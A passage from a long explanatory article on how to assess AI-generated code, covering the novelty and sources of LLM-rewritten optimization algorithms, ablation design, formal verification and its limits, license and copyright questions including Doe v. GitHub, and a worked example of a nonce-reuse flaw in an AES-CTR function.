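This version also beat the original program on all three types of network, but did worse than the simpler age rule on each. Chacón Sartori and Blum suggest that the added complexity may not have helped. A short calculation, not in their papers, offers a more specific explanation.

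The printed formula doesn't make clear whether $H$ belongs to every term of the sum or is added only once at the end. Suppose it belongs to every term, and four nodes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Then $H$ is about 1.28, and the denominator is $1 + 4 \times 1.28 \approx 6.12$:

| Original probability | With $H$ added | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.68 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 1.58 | 0.26 |
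| 0.2 | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.23 |

The age rule had made the first node four times as likely as the last, but now the first node is only about 1.2 times as likely, so that preference has nearly vanished.

The effect is even stronger in a large network. With 2,000 available nodes, $H$ can be as high as 7.6, while the average probability is 0.0005. A node that started out three times as likely as another would end up less than 0.01% more likely, so in practice the program would be choosing at random.

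If $H$ is added only once, the four results are about 0.74, 0.69, 0.65 and 0.61, which add up to 2.68 and so are not probabilities. If the code then draws a number between 0 and the total, the outcome is the same as before. If it instead draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes through the nodes in order, it picks the first node 74% of the time, the second 26% of the time and the others never, so the order of the nodes in memory would influence the search. Again, the released C++ function is the place to check.

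If the random part ignores age almost completely, it is surprising that the entropy version still beat the original. It may have done so because it chooses from all available nodes, not just a short list. Age may also still matter in the deterministic part, if that part uses the weights, because adding the same number to every probability doesn't change their order.

The entropy step also has a better-known relative. For $n$ nodes, the formula with $H$ in every term can be rewritten as

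$$P_H(v) = \frac{1}{1+nH}\,P(v) + \frac{nH}{1+nH}\cdot\frac{1}{n}$$

In the example with four nodes, this is a mixture of 16% of the old rule and 84% of an even choice. Adding a constant to every probability and rescaling is an old statistical technique called additive smoothing. GPT-4o's version differs only in taking the constant from the entropy, which makes it far larger than usual. Someone searching the literature for "entropy-adjusted selection" could easily miss the connection to additive smoothing.

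### Why novelty is hard to establish

According to Chacón Sartori and Blum, no researcher working on CMSA had considered using age in this way. Blum is in a good position to know, since he was first author of the paper that introduced CMSA and wrote a 2024 book about it. However, the two researchers describe no literature search, and their claim covers only CMSA.

Similar ideas exist under other names. Tabu search, another of the ten algorithms in the traveling salesman study, records features of recent solutions to avoid returning to them. Some versions also count how often each component has appeared and penalize the frequent ones. This is similar to preferring nodes that are not yet in the subproblem, but a search for "age" would not find it.

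A thorough search is hardly possible. Chacón Sartori and Blum mention that a GitHub search for "optimization algorithm" returns over 20,000 results, and that researchers often keep private collections of their own algorithms. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that a step is new, although a single earlier publication would prove that it isn't. Type 4 clones, which do the same thing with different code, make the search harder. For example, two programs can both use Lundy-Mees cooling even though one stores the temperature $T$ and divides it by $1+\beta T$, while the other stores $1/T$ and adds $\beta$.

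A rule can also be new even though all its parts have known origins. Age and degree were already in the program that GPT-4o received. Fractions of the form $1/(1+x)$ are a common way to favor small values, and drawing items in proportion to their weights is standard in genetic algorithms. The combination may still be new, and Chacón Sartori and Blum leave open whether the model should get credit for discovering it.

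### Comparing AI discoveries with earlier work

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), a system built to discover algorithms, has a language model write many versions of a function, scores them automatically and asks the model to improve on the best. One of its successes was a set of rules for bin packing, which means fitting items into as few containers as possible. Sim, Renau and Hart later found that these rules don't carry over well to different kinds of bin-packing problem, as Chacón Sartori and Blum note. A new rule can therefore beat older ones on the problems used to develop it without being better in general.

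AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, uses a similar loop to improve entire programs. Its best-known result, from May 2025, is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) that needs 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The usual method needs 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve's method as the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting in 56 years.

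But a method with 48 multiplications had existed since 1968. It uses an identity published by Shmuel Winograd:

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2$$

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but $x_1x_2$ depends only on a row of the first matrix and $y_1y_2$ only on a column of the second, so the program can calculate these products once and reuse them. For 4 × 4 matrices, the rows need 8 multiplications, the columns need 8, and the 16 entries of the result need 2 each, for a total of $8 + 8 + 32 = 48$.

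Winograd's identity works only if $x_2y_2$ equals $y_2x_2$, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods never swap the order of a product, so the 16 entries can themselves be matrices, and a program can apply either method repeatedly to multiply very large ones. For matrices of size $n$, AlphaEvolve's method takes roughly $n^{2.792}$ multiplications when repeated, compared with $n^{2.807}$ for Strassen's. Winograd's method can't be repeated in this way, so AlphaEvolve's result was new as a method for large matrices, even though a method with 48 multiplications already existed.

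## Finding which part of the generated code causes a gain or a fault

A programmer who has to repair or improve generated code needs to know what each step is supposed to do and what it actually contributes. Knowing a step's source helps with the first, because the source describes the intended behavior and the conditions under which the method works. Popular methods also usually have well-documented bugs and fixes.

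For example, if a comment names Lundy-Mees cooling, the programmer can check the temperatures against the published formula. Christofides' algorithm, another of the ten in the traveling salesman study, guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, but only if going through a third city is never shorter than going direct. Ticket prices often break this condition, so a poor result on a table of prices may not mean the code is faulty.

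o1's Boltzmann lines have a weakness of a well-known kind. They compute `np.exp(q_values / temperature)` directly, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds $e^x$ to zero when $x$ is below about −745. If every remaining city had a value of −1 or less and the temperature were 0.001, all the exponentials would be zero. The program would then divide zero by zero, and NumPy would refuse to draw a city. The standard fix is to subtract the largest value first, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Anyone who recognizes the formula as softmax can look this up.

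None of this requires the document that o1 learned from, since any good description of softmax would do. Identifying the wrong source could cause trouble, because a programmer who took Asadi and Littman's paper as the specification might treat the missing mellowmax equation as a bug and rewrite code that worked as intended. The paper's warning that SARSA's value estimates may never settle would still be useful, even though the paper probably isn't the source.

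### Two separate problems

It is difficult to tell which of a language model's changes improved an algorithm. Chacón Sartori and Blum argue that this is because language models can't trace the sources of their changes, but the missing sources don't cause the difficulty.

Even if o1 had correctly cited a 1996 thesis for the Boltzmann rule, the citation would not show how much the rule shortened tours in this program on these ten maps. If someone replaced the rule with epsilon-greedy and the tours became 10% longer, this test, called an ablation, would show that the rule helps. The result would be the same whether o1 had learned the rule from a thesis or a tutorial. A source that reports earlier experiments can at most suggest which component to test first.

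Chacón Sartori and Blum credit Boltzmann exploration for o1's SARSA result, but that claim needs such a test. They also mention that o1's code avoids extra data structures that could slow Python down, and a faster program could learn from more practice tours in a fixed computing time. Speed mattered in this comparison, because R1's SARSA program produced no result on the three largest maps. Changing only the selection rule in o1's program would separate the two explanations.

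### Five listed improvements

R1's genetic algorithm clearly beat the original and the other four rewrites. Its opening comment lists five improvements, so it is a good case for working out what an ablation would involve.

Chacón Sartori and Blum examined the nearest-neighbor seeding most closely, which only R1's version has. In simplified form, with the part they omit filled in from its description, the code does this:

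```python
tours = []
if size >= 5:
    for _ in range(max(1, size // 5)):
        tours.append(nearest_neighbor_tour(distances))
while len(tours) < size:
    tours.append(random_tour(distances))
```

They write that this change improves performance and speeds up convergence. That may well be true, but R1's program is also said to include four other changes, and comparing complete programs can't separate the effects of the five.

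To test a component, someone has to decide what to put in its place. *MOSAIC* (2026), which describes a system that evolves problem-solving rules, gives a simple replacement for each part it removes. For R1's program, the replacements could be:

| Listed improvement | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor tours at the start | Tours from the original's starting function |
| Rank-based fitness and tournament selection | The original's selection rule |
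| Adaptive choice among three ways of combining tours | The original's equal chance of two ways |
| Local search with 2-opt | No added local search |
| Diversity preservation | Unclear until someone finds the code responsible |

The five items contain at least seven changes, because the second and third each contain two. The second includes tournament selection and rank-based fitness. Tournament selection draws a few tours at random and keeps the shortest, so it depends only on how the tours are ordered by length. Rank-based fitness replaces the lengths with ranks, which preserves that order. If R1's program selects tours only by tournament, removing the ranks would change nothing. The third item adds a new method of combining tours and also adapts how often the program uses each method.

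### The cost of testing them

The study's ten maps have 5,132 cities in total. At one second per city and 30 runs per map, testing one version of the program takes

$$30 \times 5{,}132 \text{ s} = 153{,}960 \text{ s} \approx 43 \text{ hours}$$

Each of the five listed improvements can be on or off, so there are $2^5 = 32$ versions of the program. The table compares three ways of testing them:

| Versions tested | Number | Computing time |
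|---|---|---|
| The full program and five with one improvement removed | 6 | 11 days |
| All versions with one, three or five improvements | 16 | 29 days |
| All combinations | 32 | 57 days |

The second design, a standard shortcut in statistics, can estimate the average effect of each improvement and of each pair if effects that require three or more improvements together are negligible.

Treating the seven changes separately would give 128 versions and take about 228 days on a single processor core. The runs are independent of each other, so one of the 12-core processors in the study's cluster could test all 32 combinations in just under five days. That is manageable, but somebody would first have to separate the improvements in the code so that each can be switched off.

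Using only the four smallest maps would cut the time by 86%, but the results might not hold for larger maps. For example, Claude's version of the convex hull method did better than the original on small maps but worse on large ones.

### Components that depend on each other

Removing one improvement at a time is cheapest, but it can give a false picture if two improvements do similar work. Nearest-neighbor seeding provides better tours to start from, and 2-opt repairs poor tours during the search. Suppose the average tour exceeded the shortest possible one by these invented percentages:

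| | Without 2-opt | With 2-opt |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeding | 60% | 8% |
| With seeding | 20% | 6% |

Removing seeding from the full program reduces the gain by only 2 percentage points, and removing 2-opt reduces it by 14. These reductions total 16 points, although the two improvements together gained 54. Seeding adds 40 points when 2-opt is absent, but someone who tested only single removals would conclude that seeding is nearly useless.

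The gains from using each part alone can't simply be added together either. Seeding gains 40 points and 2-opt gains 52, but a total gain of 92 points would make the tours shorter than the shortest possible tour.

One solution is to average each improvement's gain over all the orders in which the improvements could be added. This average is called the Shapley value. Seeding gains 40 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for an average of 21. The average for 2-opt is 33, and the two averages add up to the full 54. Five improvements can be added in 120 orders, but measuring the 32 combinations is enough to calculate the averages.

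Published ablations often add components in only one order. *SysLLMatic* (2025) describes a system in which language models speed up existing software. Its ablation starts with a plain prompt, then adds performance feedback, then adds an analysis of the program. The ablation therefore measures how much the analysis helps a system that already has feedback. The benefit might be larger or smaller without feedback.

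Removing one component can also disable others. In *MOSAIC*, a run ends early if only one rule remains in its collection, because other parts of the system need two different rules to compare. A poor score after a removal may then be partly due to the run ending early. Both ablations examine the system that generates programs, but the same problem can occur inside a generated program.

### Settings and time limits

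An ablation should also account for the program's settings. The best settings that Chacón Sartori and Blum found differed widely between programs. The original genetic algorithm did best with a population of 97 and a mutation rate (how often it randomly alters a tour) of 0.02, while R1's version did best with a population of 58 and a mutation rate of 0.13.

The high mutation rate might suit R1's version because 2-opt repairs the damage mutations do. If someone removed 2-opt but kept the rate at 0.13, the program might do badly mainly because the rate no longer suited it. Testing without 2-opt at the old settings shows how much the tuned program depends on it. If the program is retuned first, the test shows how much 2-opt improves on the best program without it, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

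Retuning could easily take more computing time than the test itself. If it required 1,000 runs on maps of average size, each version would need about six more days, or 190 days for all 32.

The time limit also matters, because a local search takes time that the program could use to produce new generations of tours. Removing the search therefore has both a drawback and a benefit, and recording the number of generations in each run would help to separate the two effects.

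Some comparisons take less work. GPT-4o's entropy rule, for instance, added a step to the model's simpler age rule, so comparing the two versions already tested that step.

*From Performance to Understanding* (van Stein, Kononova and Bäck, 2025) states that systems that design algorithms with language models rarely show which components make the algorithms perform well, and that benchmark studies often lack ablations. It proposes running many combinations of components and settings on different kinds of problem, then fitting a statistical model that predicts performance. Researchers can use this model instead of running every combination, but their conclusions are then only as reliable as its predictions. The paper outlines a research program and does not test it on generated code.

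### Histories of evolved programs

R1 made all its changes in one step. Other systems improve a program over many steps, and their records can show when a gain or a fault first appeared.

LLaMEA (van Stein and Bäck, 2024) prompts a language model to write an optimization algorithm, runs it on test problems, and then prompts the model for a better one. For each program, it keeps the code, the average score, the spread of the scores and any error message. The next prompt includes this information for the best program so far, plus the names and average scores of all earlier programs. In one version, a new program replaces the best one only if it scores at least as well.

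Even a known source can contain faults. The published listing of the method compares the new program's score with that of the program just before it, which may not be the best one so far. With scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.3, the third program would replace the first as the best. This is probably a misprint, because the accompanying text describes the intended rule.

Van Stein, Kononova and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, turned such records into diagrams. Each point is a program, with its score and measurements of its code, such as its length and how deeply its statements are nested. Arrows lead from each program to those the model derived from it.

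Such a history makes some faults easy to locate. Suppose the last of 64 successive versions returns invalid tours but the original does not. A programmer can test the middle version to see which half of the history introduced the fault, then repeat the process within that half. This takes six tests if the fault persists once it appears and the test detects it reliably.

Gains are harder to locate because a model may change several things between a parent program and its child. A gain may also be due to chance. In van Stein and colleagues' main benchmark, each program's score came from 216 runs, and a system that keeps the highest scorers will sometimes keep a program that scored well by chance. Rerunning parent and child with new random numbers helps check whether the gain is real.

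The arrows also leave out part of the history. LLaMEA's prompt contains the names of all earlier programs, so a descriptive name could inspire a change even if that program is not the recorded parent. Tracing where an idea entered the search therefore requires the complete prompts.

Van Stein and colleagues also compared the measurements with the programs' scores. More complex programs tended to do better on general numerical problems and bin packing, but worse on the traveling salesman problem. The researchers describe complexity as a likely driver of performance on the numerical problems. However, LLaMEA's programs usually grew longer during a search, which could produce both results. If scores improve as programs grow, longer programs will look better. On the traveling salesman problem, one version of LLaMEA found a nearly optimal solution within its first 20 programs, so later programs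 could grow longer but hardly improve.

*LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) describes a follow-up system that asks the model to raise or lower a particular measurement of the code and labels each arrow with the request. This is closer to an experiment, but a model asked to write longer code must add something specific, and that addition may matter more than the length. The measurements also don't cover the program's settings, so a program gets the same measurements whether it is tuned well or badly.

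### Which parts of the prompt matter

*From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies how much each part of a prompt affects the algorithm a model writes. It uses AttnLRP, which takes the model's score for an output token and works backward through the layers, dividing the score among the tokens that contributed to it.

For each token $j$ in the generated code, this gives every prompt token $i$ a relevance $R_{i,j}$, which can be positive or negative. The researchers ignored the sign, rescaled the values so that they add up to 1 over the prompt, and averaged them over the set $C$ of code tokens:

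$$R_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} \frac{|R_{i,j}|}{\sum_k |R_{k,j}|}$$

They applied this to six open models solving five problems about strings of zeros and ones. Each prompt contained a task description, an earlier algorithm with its score, and a short instruction either to refine that algorithm or to write a different one. The table gives the average relevance per token, in thousandths:

| Model | Example code | Instruction | Task description | Score of the example |
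|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.23 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.68 | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.88 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.02 | 2.53 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the example code and the instruction consistently have the strongest influence. One of the two ranks first in every model, but the task description ranks second in three models. Some of the gaps are also small compared with the variation between prompts. For Qwen 3 8B, the example code averaged 1.23 with a standard deviation of 0.67.

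Per-token averages also favor short passages. If the instruction had 12 tokens and the example code had 300, the instruction would account for about 3% of the total relevance in the largest Gemma model and the code for about 31%.

The example's score had the lowest relevance in all six models, but the search may still need it, because the system uses the score to decide which program goes into the next prompt. *SimpleEvol* (2026) describes another system for evolving algorithms, in which removing the best program found so far hurt performance more than any other change in the ablation.

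Relevance scores have other limits as a guide to what caused a gain. Like document influence, they concern the text a model writes and don't measure how well the program performs. Without their sign, they also don't show whether a prompt token made a piece of code more or less likely. The researchers left out the relevance of code the model had already written, so the scores can't show how much the program depended on the prompt overall.

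Huang and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by changing the prompts. Their system regularly gives the model one of five established algorithms to refine. Removing the best of these algorithms made the results much worse on six numerical problems, although the test used different models from the relevance analysis.

They also followed the programs in one run. The 41st, which the model wrote after receiving a new example, had little in common with the first 40, but many later programs resembled it. In this case, the record of prompts makes the immediate source of the change unusually clear.

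### Repairing faulty programs

Models often help to repair the code they write. In the traveling salesman study, 43 of the 50 rewritten programs passed validation on the first attempt. The other seven took 14 rounds of correction in total. Four needed one round, two needed three, and Gemini's version of the exact method needed four. The three programs that needed three or more rounds had both crashed and produced invalid tours.

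After a crash, Chacón Sartori and Blum sent the model the error message. After an invalid tour, they told it only that the solutions were invalid, which gives no hint about where the fault is. They also lowered the temperature with each attempt, so the counts don't show how much each kind of feedback helped. They didn't compare repairs with and without a known source, which would have measured how much a source helps.

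LLaMEA automates this feedback. When a program crashes, LLaMEA gives it a score of zero and includes the error message in the next prompt. *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers* (2025) applies LLaMEA to search methods that find fast settings for other programs, and returns the stack trace to the model, which lists the function calls in progress when the program crashed. The paper describes the process as robust to errors because only programs with high measured performance survive. This protects against faults that lower the score, but a step that does nothing, or does something other than what its comment describes, can survive indefinitely.

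Getting a program to run is also easier than getting it right, as Miranda-Pena and colleagues found when they had o3-mini repair GPT-4's answers.

R1's changes may also have made its programs harder for people to debug. Chacón Sartori and Blum calculated cognitive complexity, a measure that rises when code contains many branches and nested loops. Its average over the ten algorithms rose 51%, from 45.7 for the originals to 69.1 for R1's versions. A broader maintainability index hardly changed. Both measures are calculated from the code, and nobody timed programmers looking for a fault.

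The genetic algorithm's extra logic at least came with much better tours. R1's version of adaptive large neighborhood search, which repeatedly takes a tour partly apart and rebuilds it, scored worse than the original on both measures and found no better tours. In that case, a programmer could start by removing R1's additions one at a time and restoring only those whose removal makes the results worse.

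## Deciding whether to rely on code of unknown origin

Programmers usually have to decide whether to use generated code without knowing where it came from. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that AI-generated code would be preferable to handwritten code if the AI could prove it correct. On this view, a program's origin is irrelevant once it has passed strong enough checks.

The opposing view is that programmers who know where code came from can learn things that no check of the code can show: which license applies, who wrote the code, how reliable the author's other work is, and where warnings and fixes will appear if someone finds a fault.

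### What tests and review establish

The most common kind of test runs the code on one input and compares the result with the expected one, so a pass shows only that the code handled that input correctly. Testing many random inputs supports a broader conclusion. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, a hundred random tests will miss it 90% of the time, but 3,000 will miss it only 5% of the time. These figures assume that the test inputs resemble the ones the program will receive in use, which isn't true when an attacker is looking for an input that fails.

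A test can also check a general property, such as whether a tour visits every city once, without knowing the right answer for each input. Researchers at Anthropic built an agent that works out such properties from existing code and tests them. It found bugs even in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which are among the most widely used Python packages and whose origins are well known.

Reading the code can reveal a requirement that nobody thought to test. This matters most for logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave. For example, an online shop that shows customers each other's invoices may run without errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding these bugs with language models, and the simplest methods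 worked best.

### What a proof establishes

A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or a language model then writes a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step, so nobody needs to know where the proof came from. Kleppmann points out that a model's hallucinations do no harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

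The specification is harder to check. Suppose a model writes this function to sort a list of numbers:

```python
def sort_numbers(x):
    return sorted(set(x))
```

The specification has two conditions for the result $y$. Its numbers must be in ascending order, and it must contain exactly the values that occur in $x$:

$$y_i \le y_{i+1} \text{ for all } i, \qquad v \in y \iff v \in x \text{ for all } v$$

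The function meets both conditions for every list of ordinary numbers. The proof is short: `set` keeps each value that occurs in the list, and `sorted` puts these values in order. But `set` also removes duplicates, so the function turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The proof is correct and the function is wrong, because the specification doesn't require each value to occur as often in $y$ as in $x$:

$$\mathrm{count}(v,y) = \mathrm{count}(v,x) \text{ for all } v$$

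With this condition added, only one result is possible for each list, and the proof would fail. A single test with a repeated number would also have exposed the fault.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

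The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned the expected outcomes of these tests into specifications. Claude then wrote proofs for the checker Rocq that no input below a certain size could make the test programs crash. The guarantee has clear limits:

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 entry points used by the tests | Library functions that these never reach |
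| Input | Anything under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Faults | Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers that cause none of these |
| Machine | Single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, in a model of Linux with fixed memory | Threads, libraries loaded at run time, hardware faults |

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, so for some libraries the guarantee applies only to the repaired version. To rely on one of these proofs, the strongest kind of check, a programmer has to know exactly which version of the library is in use.

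*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) lists what people still have to trust: the definitions in the specification, the model of the machine and the proof checker. Proving facts about the compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem did, at least removes the need to trust the compiler. Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

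These gaps can matter in practice. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified program for zlib, a common compression format, exposed a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the verified program depended on.

A specification can also describe the wrong thing. The Anthropic project produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how standard Python behaves. The proof couldn't show that the description was accurate, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and standard Python. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the roughly 850 that behaved differently were known edge cases.

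The human work needed for proofs is falling quickly. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that any transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the company now thinks agents could do over 95% of such a proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the difficult part is now choosing the specification and its assumptions. They work for a company that specializes in verification, but the sorting example supports their conclusion.

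This step is easier when you know what the code is meant to be. Claude could prove that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows its specification because zlib has a public standard. Anyone who recognizes generated code as zlib can check it against the same standard, regardless of what the model learned from. An unfamiliar search rule has no standard, so its users must decide for themselves what counts as correct.

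### Warnings, fixes and reputation

One of the bugs Claude found, a buffer overflow in the XML-reading library libexpat, now has a public identifier, CVE-2026-56132. Security tools check such identifiers against a program's dependency list, which names the packages it uses and their versions. If a program uses a vulnerable version of libexpat as a package, the tool can warn its owners, who then install the repaired version.

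If a language model has memorized the faulty function and writes it directly into a program, the dependency list doesn't mention libexpat, so the warning never arrives. A text search might find the copy, but only if somebody runs it against the vulnerable code.

A proof that the program can't crash would have ruled out this overflow without any knowledge of the code's origin. But the best technical argument for caring about origin is that a proof covers only the faults its specification excludes, whereas a security notice can reveal a kind of fault that nobody had thought to exclude.

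An author's reputation is weaker evidence. The 123 libraries had been tested extensively, yet some of their bugs went unnoticed for years. Reputation is also an unreliable guide to generated code, because a model that learned a routine mainly from an expert's program may still have left out a check that the expert considered essential.

### License terms

Testing code cannot show whether a programmer has permission to use it. Open-source licenses let others copy code on certain conditions. One of the most common is attribution, which means keeping the author's name, copyright notice and license text with any copy. Copyleft licenses such as the GPL also require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same license.

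In the United States, copyright protects how a program is written, not the method it carries out. Anyone can use the Boltzmann rule, for example, but copying somebody's 300-line implementation of it requires a license. A Type 1 or Type 2 clone of a substantial function can therefore raise a license question, while a Type 4 clone usually doesn't.

*LiCoEval*, by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), was the first large test of whether models give correct license information. They looked for a level of similarity to existing code too high to be a coincidence, then measured how often the output of 14 models reached it and whether the models could give the correct license. Even the best models produced code this similar in 0.88 to 2.01% of cases. Most models failed to give accurate license information, particularly for copyleft code.

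These rates are low for a single function, but the chance of at least one copy grows with the size of the program. If each function independently had a 0.88% chance of being such a copy, a program with 200 functions would have an 83% chance of containing at least one. Everyday code may have a lower rate, since much of it depends on the project around it.

Ding and colleagues found that some newer models reproduce large parts of complete programs. They did not test whether the models could name the licenses, and they measured similarity differently from *LiCoEval*, so the two studies don't show a trend. But the finding is reason enough for a team to run a reference check on any large program an agent wrote from scratch.

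A check that finds matching code can still miss the right license, because the matching repository may have copied the code and dropped the license notice. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a tool that looks for the likely origin and license of generated code, but the tool has the same problem.

### Doe v. GitHub

The main American lawsuit about generated code does not settle what obligations a programmer who uses such code has to the original author. In 2022, a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot could reproduce their code without the notices that their licenses require. They gave examples of it doing so almost word for word. They relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name.

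On September 16, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against the programmers on this claim. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), Judge Miller wrote that they faced a substantial enough risk of harm to bring the case. But the law prohibits removing names from an existing copy, and by the programmers' own account, Copilot generates a new work that never contained their names. The court declined to consider their "input" theory, which concerns training, because they had forfeited it.

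The appeal did not cover two claims for breach of contract. The complaint no longer contains any other claims, so the court had no reason to decide whether a close copy infringes copyright. The ruling also concerns the companies that make the tools, so a business that sells a program containing copied code could still face a claim from the code's author.

In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) welcomes the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief in the case, and argues that the programmers were trying to turn a narrow rule into a new source of liability. However, the ruling removes one legal reason for companies to keep authors' names attached to what their models reproduce.

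The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Doe v. GitHub* may have effects beyond code. Anthropic cited it one day later in a case brought by music publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The court had scheduled a hearing in that case for October 21.

European courts have addressed memorization more directly. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, holding that a model's parameters contained copies of song lyrics it had memorized and could reproduce. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. Both were first-instance rulings and neither concerned code, but the Munich court's reasoning could apply to a program that a model reproduces almost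 completely.

American courts also disagree about whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. A federal appeals panel rejected the fair use defense of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on summaries from the Westlaw database. Ross has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. A California judge found that Meta's training on books was fair use, and 13 authors want to appeal that decision, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Both cases are about training, not about whether a customer may use a particular function that a model generates.

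### How far developers trust generated code

Many developers distrust generated code but don't always check it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 46% said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% said they trusted it. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, reported in January 2026 that 96% of the developers it surveyed did not fully trust generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

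*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks, some with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and some without. Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and worked more on their prompts produced code with fewer vulnerabilities.

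That model is far weaker than current ones, so the experiment can't show how secure generated code is today. Its finding about confidence may still hold. If people can't tell which programs are faulty, they can't reliably choose which to examine more closely, so a team does better to base the level of checking on how much harm a fault would do.

### Records worth keeping

Nobody can reconstruct most of the circumstances of a model's run afterward. The output varies randomly, companies retire old models, and web pages change. But a team can save a good deal at the time with little effort:

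| Record | What it can show later | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, with attached files | Whether a passage or idea was already in the prompt | Where the model learned the rest |
| Text of retrieved pages | What other material the model received | Whether that material affected the code |
| Model version, settings and date | Which files to recheck if that version turns out to make a certain mistake | Which training documents mattered |
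| Dependency list with versions | Which security notices apply | Library code that the model copied into the program |
| Later edits and test results | What people changed and checked | Faults that no test covered |

A team that knows the model version can use its training cutoff date to work out which fixes to look for, though not to identify the code's source. A model can't have learned a fix that appeared after its training data ended. If it reproduces a libexpat function from memory and its data ended before the function was repaired, the copy will probably contain the fault.

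The records should distinguish code the model wrote from code that was in the prompt. R1 and o1, for example, produced their optimization programs by reworking programs from pyCombinatorial. That library's license applies to any of its code that remains, even if nobody finds out where the new steps came from.

### A sorting helper

Suppose an assistant writes a ten-line function that sorts a list of numbers. Each list has only one correct result, which contains every value as many times as the original did, in sorted order. A programmer can therefore compare the function with Python's built-in `sorted` on thousands of random lists, including empty lists and lists with duplicates. If the function sorts records instead of numbers, the programmer also has to decide whether records with equal keys should keep their original order.

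The origin hardly matters for code this common. The function is safe to use after these tests, although calling `sorted` directly would be simpler.

The decision changes if the assistant writes several hundred lines of highly optimized sorting code. Such code is much more likely to follow one particular implementation, which has its own license and history of fixes. Using a maintained library then makes more sense than investigating where the code came from.

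### An encryption routine

Now suppose the assistant writes this function with a Python encryption library:

```python
def encrypt(key, message):
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CTR, nonce=bytes(8))
    return cipher.encrypt(message)
```

AES is a standard encryption method. In the mode used here, it generates a stream of bytes $k$ from the key and a second value, the nonce, and combines the stream with the message using exclusive or, written $\oplus$. Applying the same stream again restores the message, so a test that encrypts and decrypts a thousand messages will pass, and a proof that decryption always restores the original would be correct.

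But the nonce is always eight zero bytes, so every message under the same key gets the same stream. Anyone who intercepts two encrypted messages $c_1$ and $c_2$ can combine them to cancel it:

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (m_1 \oplus k) \oplus (m_2 \oplus k) = m_1 \oplus m_2$$

An attacker who knows the first message can then read the second without the key, up to the length of the shorter one. The function also cannot detect whether someone has altered a message in transit.

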